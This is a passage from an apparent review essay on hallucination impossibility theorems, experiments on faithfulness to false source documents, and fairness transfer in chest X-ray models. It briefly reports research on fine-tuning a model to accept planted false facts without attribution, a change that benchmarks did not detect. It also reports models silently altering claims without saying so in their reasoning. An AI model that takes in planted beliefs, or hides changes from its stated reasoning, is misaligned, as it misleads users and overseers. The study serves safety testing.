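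In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries, counted as exact matches with results newer than the model. The ratio holds for any training method, provided the training data is the model's only evidence. A model that can run an experiment or check a proof can discard false conjectures before reporting them.

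### From recognising errors to making them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer prompts, to training text that includes "I don't know", and to errors of every kind. They divide plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and treat hallucinations as errors that contain a plausible falsehood. They argue that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

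The recognition task uses a mixture of examples, half of them valid text and half errors picked at random. Any language model can attempt it by labelling an output valid if it gives that output a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid outputs, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

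The last term, δ, is a simple kind of miscalibration. It compares how often outputs above the threshold occur in the model's text and in the training text.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model labels every date an error because 1/365 is lower. It classifies all the random errors correctly and all the valid examples incorrectly, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Doubling this and subtracting 1/364 gives a lower bound of 99.7% on the model's error rate. Its actual error rate when it guesses a date at random is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

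Counting the model's errors above and below the threshold shows why the inequality holds in general. Twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid text below it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/*E*, so these errors make up at least that share of its output. If δ is small, the model's output falls below the threshold about as often as valid text does. Valid outputs below the threshold can account for at most *V*/*E* of the model's output, so the rest of its output below the threshold must be errors.

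The first stage of training tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and good training would already have made that correction. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, have other objectives and can make δ large again. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have been through just the first stage.

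For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate given by the inequality depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in 100 million training examples, a calibrated base model must get at least about 18% wrong. The same inequality also covers errors that a model could avoid by reading the whole sentence. Older models that looked at only the last two words could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because the version beginning "He lost it" also ends in "out of". If the two versions are equally common, such a model must be wrong at least half the time.

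Counting letters is a more recent case. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells out the word and correctly counts one. A high error rate by itself therefore doesn't show whether the information was missing or the model was poor.

### Grading that never rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that hallucinations persist through later training because right-or-wrong grading never makes abstaining the best choice, however uncertain the model is about the answer.

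They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 at 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score from answering. Abstaining scores zero in every column.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
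|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 75%, for example, a model does better to abstain at 60% and to answer at 80%.

The argument concerns only what a test rewards, so developers can still train a model to abstain and accept a lower score. The conflict disappears if the test penalises wrong answers as described above, but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong. Giving a model a search engine does not solve the problem, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

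If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, no single model does best under every possible penalty, unless it is always right. For example, a model tuned for a 50% threshold would answer a question when it is 60% confident, but under a 90% threshold that answer would lose three points on average. If the question states the threshold, one model can adjust its behaviour and do best at every threshold.

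### Avoiding every falsehood while covering every truth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a different setting in 2024, called *language generation in the limit*. An algorithm sees an endless stream of examples from an unknown set. It is given a list of candidate sets that includes the unknown one, and has to produce new members of the unknown set. Theorists call each set a language, but it can stand for all the true statements in some field, so that a hallucination is any output outside the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Their algorithm does this by covering less and less of the set over time.

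Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether an algorithm can avoid that loss. They want two properties as the number of examples grows:

- Consistency: the chance that the algorithm is able to produce anything outside the set, or merely repeat its examples, falls to zero.
- Breadth: the chance that it is able to produce every member it has not yet seen rises to one.

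A simple list of candidates shows the conflict. Every candidate contains all the even numbers. One also contains all the odd numbers, while each of the others contains the odd numbers only up to some limit. Suppose the odd numbers in the examples so far run up to 99. An algorithm that can produce 101 hallucinates if the limit is 99, but one that can't produce it lacks breadth if there is no limit. More examples can't show whether there is a limit, because any finite collection of odd numbers fits both a high limit and no limit. The algorithm can be consistent by producing only even numbers, but then it never covers the odd ones.

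Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no model that writes one piece of text at a time, as language models do, can have both consistency and breadth on a list where no algorithm could eventually identify the right set from examples alone. Most interesting lists are of this kind. If a model had both properties, an algorithm could use it to identify the set, which is impossible by assumption. Even a model that may leave out finitely many members cannot be consistent on these lists if its range of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

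The conflict disappears if the algorithm also sees examples of what is false. In the case above, learning that 101 is outside the set rules out every higher limit. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. However, the proof requires feedback that eventually covers every possible statement, which human raters cannot provide.

Consistency is also a very strict requirement, because a single possible falsehood violates it, however unlikely the model is to produce it. Breadth is just as strict, but a weaker version is much easier to achieve. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that makes only finitely many errors and still covers at least half of the set in the long run. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the examples it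 is given, and these can use up the other half.

Panigrahi and colleagues allow errors to continue forever and measure the error rate, the long-run share of steps at which the output is wrong. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of candidate sets for which some algorithm can achieve that rate but none can achieve a lower one. For one collection, every algorithm has some set from which it never produces a correct output. All these collections are uncountable, meaning that their sets cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas a countable collection can contain every set that a computer program could define. We can therefore infer little from these results about how often practical systems must be wrong.

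They also consider the hallucination rate and breadth together. For any breadth up to one half and any hallucination rate above zero, they construct a list on which an algorithm can achieve both figures but cannot improve either. The two limits are separate, so on such a list an algorithm cannot lower its hallucination rate even by giving up all breadth, and cannot increase its breadth by hallucinating more.

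In ordinary tests as well as in these proofs, an algorithm that repeats correct outputs often and produces each false one only once can have a low error rate per step, even if most of its distinct outputs are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove separate versions of their results for algorithms that are not allowed to repeat outputs.

### Questions that no program can settle

Other proofs come from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate at all. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct answer. They number a series of models and a series of questions, then construct a world where the correct answer to each question is one that no model up to that question's number gives. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every model in the series likewise makes infinitely many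 errors.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees with the conclusion but not the argument. One objection is that real inputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many questions, and a large enough training set could contain all the answers. This is true but of little practical help, since even short prompts allow far more combinations than any training set could hold. A more serious objection is that the proof's definition counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which rules out the most obvious way of avoiding errors.

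According to Xu, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reply that infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of all answers. A model that is wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate approaches zero. They prove that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which concerns the number of errors rather than their frequency.

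The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the training data. Bowen Xu considers this unrealistic and argues that a model will inevitably make errors when the world departs from its past experience. Xu bases this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is better than another without some assumption about the problems it will face. The theorem shows that success is not guaranteed, but it does not show that a model will fail on the new questions people actually ask.

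Xu also rejects abstention as a way to avoid hallucination, because a model that answered only from memory could not work out 1 × 2 from the rules it had learned. This argument does not rule out a model that generalises where it has good grounds and abstains elsewhere.

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what remains of the problem when a system is allowed to abstain. A hallucination here is a wrong "yes" or "no", never an abstention. A system can avoid all hallucinations by always abstaining, so the question is how much it can answer without hallucinating.

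The axioms of ordinary arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest undecided. A classical theorem shows that no program can always finish and answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could add the answers to a finite number and produce the program that the theorem rules out.

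The conflict disappears if the program may run forever. It can then search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and it will eventually find one if either exists. The conflict also disappears in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a known procedure settles every statement. Imamura presents this as an application of old results, not a new theorem, and does not estimate how often a language model must abstain on the questions people ask.

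### Excess confidence without a false answer

The title of Karpowicz (2025), *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, overstates what the theorems prove. Karpowicz defines hallucination as confidence beyond what a model's internal parts support, so an answer can be a hallucination in this sense and still be correct. Karpowicz says explicitly that the theorems do not prove any output false.

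The argument treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. Ideally, such a system would have four properties:

- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The credits and charges that the parts receive for their contributions add up to zero, which is meant to prevent the system from creating confidence out of nothing.
- Every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
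- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

The first theorem adapts a known result that truthful bidding and the best outcome in an auction can be incompatible with a balanced budget. In Karpowicz's version, the four properties conflict when all the parts share some relevant fact and compete to assert it. The conflict disappears if the parts do not compete in this way.

A second theorem concerns parts that each give a probability to the next word. The credits and charges fail to balance if the parts give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next, because the penalty for their average forecast is lower than the average of their separate penalties. For example, if two parts give that word probabilities of 80% and 20%, their average forecast is 50%, which has a standard penalty (the negative logarithm) of 0.69, while the average of their separate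 penalties is 0.92. This mismatch arises whether or not the word is true.

A third theorem proves that a mismatch exists in a simplified transformer even without disagreement. But the mismatch's size depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, and it can change while the output stays the same, so it cannot show whether an answer is false. Karpowicz does not test whether the parts of real models compete as the first theorem requires.

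Karpowicz's opening example also doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable. A user asks how trade talks ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could reply that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz describes this answer as truthful and as using the available knowledge. Its only fault is that users may find it less satisfying than an invented result.

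### How these theorems compare with the fairness theorem

The fairness theorem concerns criteria that people want for different reasons, and a developer can check its condition in advance. Chouldechova's identity also gives the size of the conflict. Of the hallucination proofs, Kalai and Vempala's bound comes closest to meeting these standards. Its condition, the share of facts seen only once in training, can be measured in principle. The bound also gives the size of the conflict and holds for every training method.

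The main difference is what a developer has to give up. Unequal error rates and uncalibrated risk scores each harm somebody, but a person who asks about a birthday loses nothing if the model produces unseen dates less often than real text does. A finished model can give up this kind of calibration and keep the kind users need, in which its confidence matches its accuracy. The loss is greater in research, where people want statements that nobody has made before. There, the ratio derived by Uzunoglu and colleagues describes a real conflict between making discoveries and avoiding errors.

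Two other results each show that two properties people want are incompatible. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model that avoids every falsehood cannot cover every truth, and Imamura shows that a model that is never wrong cannot answer every settled question in finite time. Both theorems cover only perfect performance, so neither shows how much coverage a model must lose if its users can accept one wrong answer in a thousand. The fairness theorem, by contrast, has an approximate version that allows small deviations.

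The remaining results are less like the fairness theorem. The proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli shows only that the number of errors never reaches zero. The scoring argument shows a conflict between abstaining and getting the highest expected score, but changing the grading removes it. Karpowicz shows that four properties conflict, but one is a bookkeeping rule that no user would notice. None of the theorems shows that improving factuality must worsen source faithfulness or reasoning faithfulness.

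None of these proofs implies that a fix tuned on one task will fail on another, because none includes both a fix and a second task. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of error but prove nothing about it. Their scoring argument implies that a model tuned for one hidden penalty will do badly under a very different one, but this is a change of measure on the same task.

Kalai and Vempala's bound has a version that covers several kinds of fact, with a separate minimum hallucination rate for each. If half of all lunches appear only once in the training text and hardly any book titles do, a calibrated base model must invent many lunches but need not invent titles. A developer could therefore expect lunches to be the harder case. But the bound describes the model before any fix, so it cannot show how much of a fix's effect on titles would carry over to lunches.

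In the clearest failure of transfer in this literature, Miao and Kearns found that repeating some training examples late in training reduced hallucination in two sizes of T5 but increased it in two sizes of GPT-2, another family of transformers. Repeating them early reduced hallucination by 8 to 10% in GPT-2 but made little difference in T5. The bound is the same for both families, so it does not explain why the fix worked at different times.

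## Experiments that change only whether a source document is true

None of the theorems so far forces a choice between source faithfulness and factuality, but many models sacrifice one of them when a source is wrong. Suppose a document reports that a large study has confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. This is false and dangerous, since sleeping on the back lowers the risk of sudden infant death. A model that has to summarise the document can respond in at least five ways:

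| Response | Example | Faithful to the source? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim as fact | "Infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes | No |
| Attributes the claim | "The document says that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes | Yes |
| Attributes it and adds a separate correction | The same, then "Note: doctors advise putting infants on their backs." | Yes | Yes |
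| Silently corrects it | "Infants sleep most safely on their backs." | No | Yes |
| Refuses | "I can't summarise this document." | Reports nothing | Asserts nothing |

If the source's claim were true, repeating it would be both faithful to the source and accurate. The two criteria conflict only when the source is wrong, and even then a model can meet both by saying where the claim comes from. Correcting the claim without saying so can fail both. For example, "The study found that infants sleep most safely on their backs" gives good advice but misreports the study, so the sentence is both unfaithful and false.

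Attribution works even if the model cannot determine whether the claim is true, but a reader may take a neutral report as an endorsement. A separate correction prevents this only if the model detects the error.

The two criteria can conflict only when a document is false, just as the conditions in the fairness theorem conflict only when base rates differ. But when base rates differ, every imperfect score violates at least one fairness condition, whereas a model given a false document can still meet both criteria by adding a few words that mention the source. Meeting both becomes impossible only if the model must answer without mentioning the source, as in a multiple-choice test. Another difference is that a developer can measure base rates in advance but usually can't know which of a user's documents are false.

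### A true and a false version of 940 documents

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with false documents. It used 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair differ only in the claim. One makes a claim that models generally accept, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun", and the other makes one they reject, such as "The Sun orbits around the Earth". The claims concern health, science or stereotypes about groups of people in 386 pairs, and plain facts or mathematics in 248. The remaining 306 pairs cover contested questions, such as the effects of immigration on wages, and serve as a control because models should have no firm view of the answer.

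Each model summarised every document in one sentence, and another language model judged whether the summary reported the claim unchanged. The main measure, *FaithGap*, is the share of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the share for rejected claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, faithfully summarised 99.0% of documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with rejected claims, so its gap is 32.3 points.

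This was the largest gap among 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from partway through training), and the smallest was 3.8 points. Every checkpoint faithfully summarised at least 94.5% of the documents with accepted claims, so poor summarising can't explain the gaps. On contested questions, every gap was within four points of zero, which suggests that models alter a claim mainly when they have learned a firm opposing view.

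The gap averaged 16.8 points on facts and mathematics and 30.7 points on the safety-related documents about health, science and stereotypes. The first figure is a better estimate of the effect of falsehood alone, because many false claims in the second group are also offensive. For example, one pair contrasts the claim that people of all religions vary widely in behaviour with the claim that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. A model may alter the second claim because it is false, hateful or both.

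### Model size, reasoning and training stage

Two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, have public checkpoints from successive stages of training. The table gives their gaps in percentage points after fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers), and after a last stage of reinforcement learning:

| | Example answers | Preference training | Finished model |
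|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled the gap in all four models. It also made the changes harder to notice. Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 2.8% of the rejected claims before preference training and 23.9% afterwards.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful. In all five open families they tested, the larger finished model had the larger gap. In Llama 3.1, the gap rose from 7.2 points in the 8B version to 26.1 in the 70B version. But size alone cannot be the cause, since the larger Tulu-3 model had the smaller gap before preference training. The pattern is also weaker across families. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had gaps of 20.5 and 15.8 points, both smaller than Llama 3.1 70B's.

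Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the summary widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, and the gap reached 40.7 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The reasoning step narrowed the gap in all four Tulu-3 checkpoints taken after preference training. Claude's gap hardly changed, but only because its summaries became less faithful for both kinds of claim. They were faithful for 42.4% of the accepted claims and 10.3% of the rejected ones.

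Claude's reasoning usually included arguments that the document was untrustworthy, and many of its summaries described the document as fabricated or hypothetical. These summaries count as unfaithful to the source, but the grounds for them were in the reasoning. In 13.4% of GPT-4o's responses to rejected claims, the model changed the claim, but its reasoning covered matters such as the study's design without any mention of the change. These responses fail on reasoning faithfulness as well as faithfulness to the source.

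To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8B model with and without safety examples, repeating some of the other examples to keep the amount of data equal. After preference training, the model trained without safety examples had a smaller gap on safety-related documents (32.9 points, compared with 40.4) but a larger one on facts and mathematics (25.0 points, compared with 20.8). Removing the safety examples therefore reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and it lowered the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

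They call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety-related documents, but more than four fifths of the gap on those documents remained without that training. One possible reason is that their filter was meant to remove refusals, warnings and moralising but keep answers that only correct a fact. A model that learns to correct false claims in conversation may also correct them in summaries.

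Scores from the Tulu-3 reward model, which rates answers according to raters' preferences, give this explanation some support. When the responses came from fixed templates, the model scored the faithful one higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% of pairs on safety-related claims, but in only 23.1% of pairs on non-mathematical facts. The higher scores for faithful responses on safety-related claims did not hold when models had written the responses. One comparison found no significant difference between faithful and unfaithful responses. Another scored responses from successive steps of preference training, and the unfaithful ones had the higher average score at every step. That difference was significant at all eight steps for OLMo-3 7B and at four of ten for Tulu-3 8B.

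### What the measure counts as unfaithful

The judge chose among eight labels, of which FaithGap counts only two as faithful: reporting the claim unchanged, and doing so with a separate disclaimer. The other six include hedging, refusing and silently reversing the claim. Treating these alike hides large differences between models. On the safety-related documents with rejected claims, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 70B after preference training silently reversed 46.9% of the same claims. The two models' overall gaps are almost equal, at 32.3 and 31.2 points, even though a silent reversal misinforms users about the document and a refusal leaves them knowing they have no summary.

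A more serious problem is that the judge's instructions list "according to the document" as a phrase that weakens a claim, and require summaries with such phrases to be labelled as hedging. A summary that attributes the claim to the document can therefore count as unfaithful, even though it satisfies both criteria. A summary beginning "A study confirmed that" counts as faithful, although it presents a false claim as established.

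The distinction between a disclaimer and a correction is just as fine. A summary passes if it includes a bracketed note that the claim contradicts standard theory, but fails if it gives the correct value in a sentence beginning "However". In both cases, the reader learns what the document says and that it is wrong. The majority vote of five human annotators matched the judge's verdict on faithfulness for all 100 summaries in a sample. But the annotators used the same definitions as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the definitions are right.

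A further test avoids most of this difficulty by asking models to judge, from the document alone, whether it supports its own central claim, contradicts it or does neither. Attribution makes no difference here because the question is already about the source. The average gap on safety-related documents across 19 open checkpoints was still 33.0 points, so models do misreport false documents, even if FaithGap overstates how often their summaries mislead.

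The constructed documents may also produce unusually severe failures. Zahraei and colleagues asked seven models to summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the plain prompt, the judge marked between 37.2% and 45.7% of each model's summaries as unfaithful, mostly for hedging. Some of the hedged summaries may have been good, since the hedging label also covers attributing the claim. Only two of all 4,592 responses, with and without step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed the claim. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%, whereas it usually raised the rate on the constructed documents.

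### An instruction that banned disclaimers

Zahraei and colleagues also tried a prompt that told 15 models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. The share of rejected claims that models reported faithfully rose by a median of 8.8 percentage points. It rose from 78.6% to 96.1% in GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% in DeepSeek-V3, but fell in four models.

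Gemma-3 12B had the largest drop. On documents containing stereotypes, its share of faithful summaries fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Many of its earlier summaries had restated the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The new instruction banned all comments, including these disclaimers, and the disclaimers disappeared.

A summary without a disclaimer can still be faithful, so the ban alone doesn't explain the fall. The model must also have hedged, altered or declined to report claims that it had previously reported with a disclaimer. An instruction that asks for attribution and allows a separate note might avoid this, but Zahraei and colleagues did not test one.

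### Whether the three goals form a trilemma

Zahraei and colleagues describe their results as a trilemma, a structural conflict between capability, alignment and faithfulness, but the criteria are compatible. Under their scoring, a response that adds a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful, so every false document in the test has a possible response that is both faithful and truthful. Gemma-3 27B gave such a response to 24.4% of the safety-related false documents without any special instruction. The experiments do show that common training methods often fail to satisfy the criteria together.

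A developer's ban on repeating certain content, such as a racial slur or instructions for making a weapon, does conflict with reporting that content in a summary. But the conflict would remain even if the content were true.

An experiment with different preference data offers some evidence about what better training could achieve. Zahraei and colleagues started with the version of Tulu-3 8B from before preference training, which had a gap of 6.3 points. Standard preference training widened the gap to 21.6 points. Training instead on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a false document avoided most of that increase, but still widened the gap to 10.7 points. The researchers did not measure how the change affected safety or capability.

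A steering vector had a larger effect in Gemma-3 27B, where it raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. Doubling the best dose made the effect collapse.

Models can also fail in the opposite direction. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) took questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, a different medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, so a trial might appear to show that heroin improves health. None of the nine models refused, and they rarely expressed doubt. Even when they were told to be sceptical, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was 13 or more percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

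The questions were about what the studies showed, so answers that followed the evidence were faithful to the source. But they lacked a warning, which would also have let the models in the summarising test report a false claim without endorsing it. Topic may affect which failure occurs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered more accurately on COVID-19 misinformation than on general health misinformation, possibly because developers had trained them more heavily on COVID-19.

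### Answers that leave no room for attribution

Some tasks require an answer without attribution, so the model has to decide whether to trust the source. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) scores this by averaging a model's accuracy with correct and with incorrect contexts. A correct context can bring accuracy to 100%, but with an incorrect one the model has only its own knowledge. If it answers a share *q* of questions correctly without any context, its best possible average is therefore (1 + *q*)/2, or 80% for a model that knows 60% of the answers. The shortfall comes from missing information, and the model could avoid it by attributing its answer to the source where the task allows.

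Models often follow a false passage even when they know the answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with one of two misleading passages, both pointing to the same wrong answer. One passage makes a false claim about the subject of the question, and the other makes a true claim about a different time, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asks about 2015. On questions the models had answered correctly without context, they chose the wrong answer 75.4% of the time with the false passage and 29.3% of the time with the true one.

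The prompt did not say how to use the passages, so following a false one is partly a reasonable guess about what the user wants. That doesn't justify wrong answers after true passages, because a careful reader can accept those passages and still answer correctly. In a separate task, the models recognised only 62.4% of the true passages as about something else. When they recognised this, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

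Adding a passage with the correct answer reduced errors caused by the true but irrelevant passage to 0.9%, and errors caused by the false passage to 21.0%. False passages misled the models 38.1% of the time when they came before the correct passage, but 3.9% when they came after it. Both orders contained the same information, so much of this failure could be avoided.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. This roughly halved the errors from the irrelevant passages, mainly because the models abstained much more, but it also reduced accuracy when the correct passage was available. Like the invented Fix A, the instruction seems mostly to have moved the models along a trade-off curve.

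### Training models to follow the context

Developers often want a model to trust the documents it receives over its memory, which may be out of date. They commonly train it on contexts that contradict what it knows. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) includes contexts that go against common sense in its training data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains mainly on contexts that contradict the model's knowledge, so that it learns to trust the supplied evidence. Such training can teach a model to follow its sources, but it also rewards the model for accepting false statements.

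*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback in training that teaches models to follow examples in a prompt. The test contains 3,500 questions in seven subjects. Each prompt presents a pseudoscientific rule with worked examples that follow it, then asks a question about the real world. The wording indicates that the rule is only somebody's personal theory, for example. MetaICL and Symbol Tuning, two established methods for strengthening a model's ability to pick up a rule from examples, reduced accuracy on these questions by up to 14.95 points compared with the same model without this training.

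More capable models did not reliably do better. Among six models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did best. When it gave either the real answer or the one that followed from the false rule, it gave the real answer 55.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% in the smallest model to 72.3% in the largest tested, while the share of real answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

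Li and colleagues then trained models on matched pairs of prompts. The examples in one prompt follow a rule that applies to the question, and those in the other follow a rule that doesn't. The correct answer is the same in both, so a model can't succeed by always following the examples or always ignoring them. Across four models, this training raised scores on the ordinary test by an average of 5.8 points and accuracy on the misleading questions by 9.2 points. Because both improved, the trade-off in the earlier methods was avoidable. However, the training and test prompts contain similar clues that a rule doesn't apply, so the gain may be smaller for a false document that contains no such clue.

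Training can also stop a model from attributing a claim to its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this deliberately in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, because researchers sometimes need a model to accept a false premise during a safety test. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents that take some fact for granted, each preceded by a special tag stating that fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as the source.

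With ten thousand training facts, this rate rose from 9% to 86%. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, so part of the rise reflects the trained model no longer naming the source rather than accepting more false facts. The trained model sometimes invented supporting details and dismissed the true fact as outdated. Its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within noise of the original's, so those tests would not have revealed the change.

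## Fairness fixes tested on data from other places and tasks

None of the proofs so far predicts that a fix will fail on new data, so the evidence for this kind of failure comes from experiments. Some of the most thorough experiments are in medicine, where several hospitals have published large collections of X-rays with diagnoses and patients' ages and sexes. Researchers can use these to make a model fair on one hospital's patients and then check it on another's.

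### How two hospitals' data can differ

Suppose hospital A trains a model to detect fluid around the lungs and adjusts it until it misses the same share of sick women as of sick men. Hospital B then starts using the model. Any difference between the two hospitals' data is a distribution shift, and Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, classify shifts by what changes:

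- A *demographic shift* changes the make-up of the patients. Hospital B might treat more old people.
- A *covariate shift* changes the inputs, even for patients of the same group with the same diagnosis. Hospital B might use a different X-ray machine.
- A *label shift* changes how often patients in a group have a diagnosis. Fluid might be more common among hospital B's older men, or its doctors might record it by a different rule.
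- A *compound shift* combines several of these. A new machine might produce different images and also attract healthier patients.

Equal error rates can come apart even if the model is exactly as good as before on every kind of scan. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, explain this with simple arithmetic. In this invented example, hospital A takes half its X-rays with a portable machine and hospital B takes 90% with one:

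| | Sick women missed | Sick men missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 10% | 20% |
| Portable machine | 30% | 20% |
| Hospital A overall | 20% | 20% |
| Hospital B overall | 28% | 20% |

Hospital A's adjustment made two opposite gaps cancel out, but only when half the scans are portable. An and colleagues prove that a change in the mix of scans can't cause a gap if the error rates are equal between groups on each kind of scan separately. This helps only with the kinds of scan hospital A already has. If hospital B owns a machine hospital A never used, hospital A's data can't show how the model will perform on it.

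If the disease becomes more or less common but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, error rates that were equal across groups stay equal. The model still misses the same share of the sick and falsely flags the same share of the healthy. But if the disease becomes more common in only one group, the model will flag a larger share of that group, which breaks demographic parity's requirement of equal flagging rates. Whether a fix still works therefore depends on the fairness criterion as well as on how the data changed.

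### A test of 3,456 chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest of these tests in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained models on 357,167 X-rays from Boston, each to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any disease.

They compared ordinary training with five alternatives. ReSample and GroupDRO change how much weight each group of patients has in training. DANN and CDANN train the model against a second network that predicts a patient's group from the model's internal features, so that the features contain less information about the group. The fifth method averages the model's weights over the course of training and is not designed specifically for fairness. They trained 3,456 models, one for every combination of four tasks, four ways of dividing patients (by age,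 race, sex, and sex with race), six methods, 12 settings and three random starts.

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error. This rate was the share of sick patients the model missed for the three diseases, and the share of sick patients it declared healthy for predicting the absence of disease.

The fixes worked on the Boston data. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients over 80 and those under 40 was 20 points, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it with little loss in the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones.

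Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that ranked patients well in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, with patients divided by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients divided by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. Only one outside collection, CheXpert from California, records race, so the results involving race compare only Boston and California.

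Moving a model to a new place can also create a gap where there was almost none. One model was trained in California to recognise X-rays without disease. There, the share of sick patients it declared healthy differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points. No correction based on the California gap could have prevented this, because that gap was already close to zero.

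### The models that stayed fair

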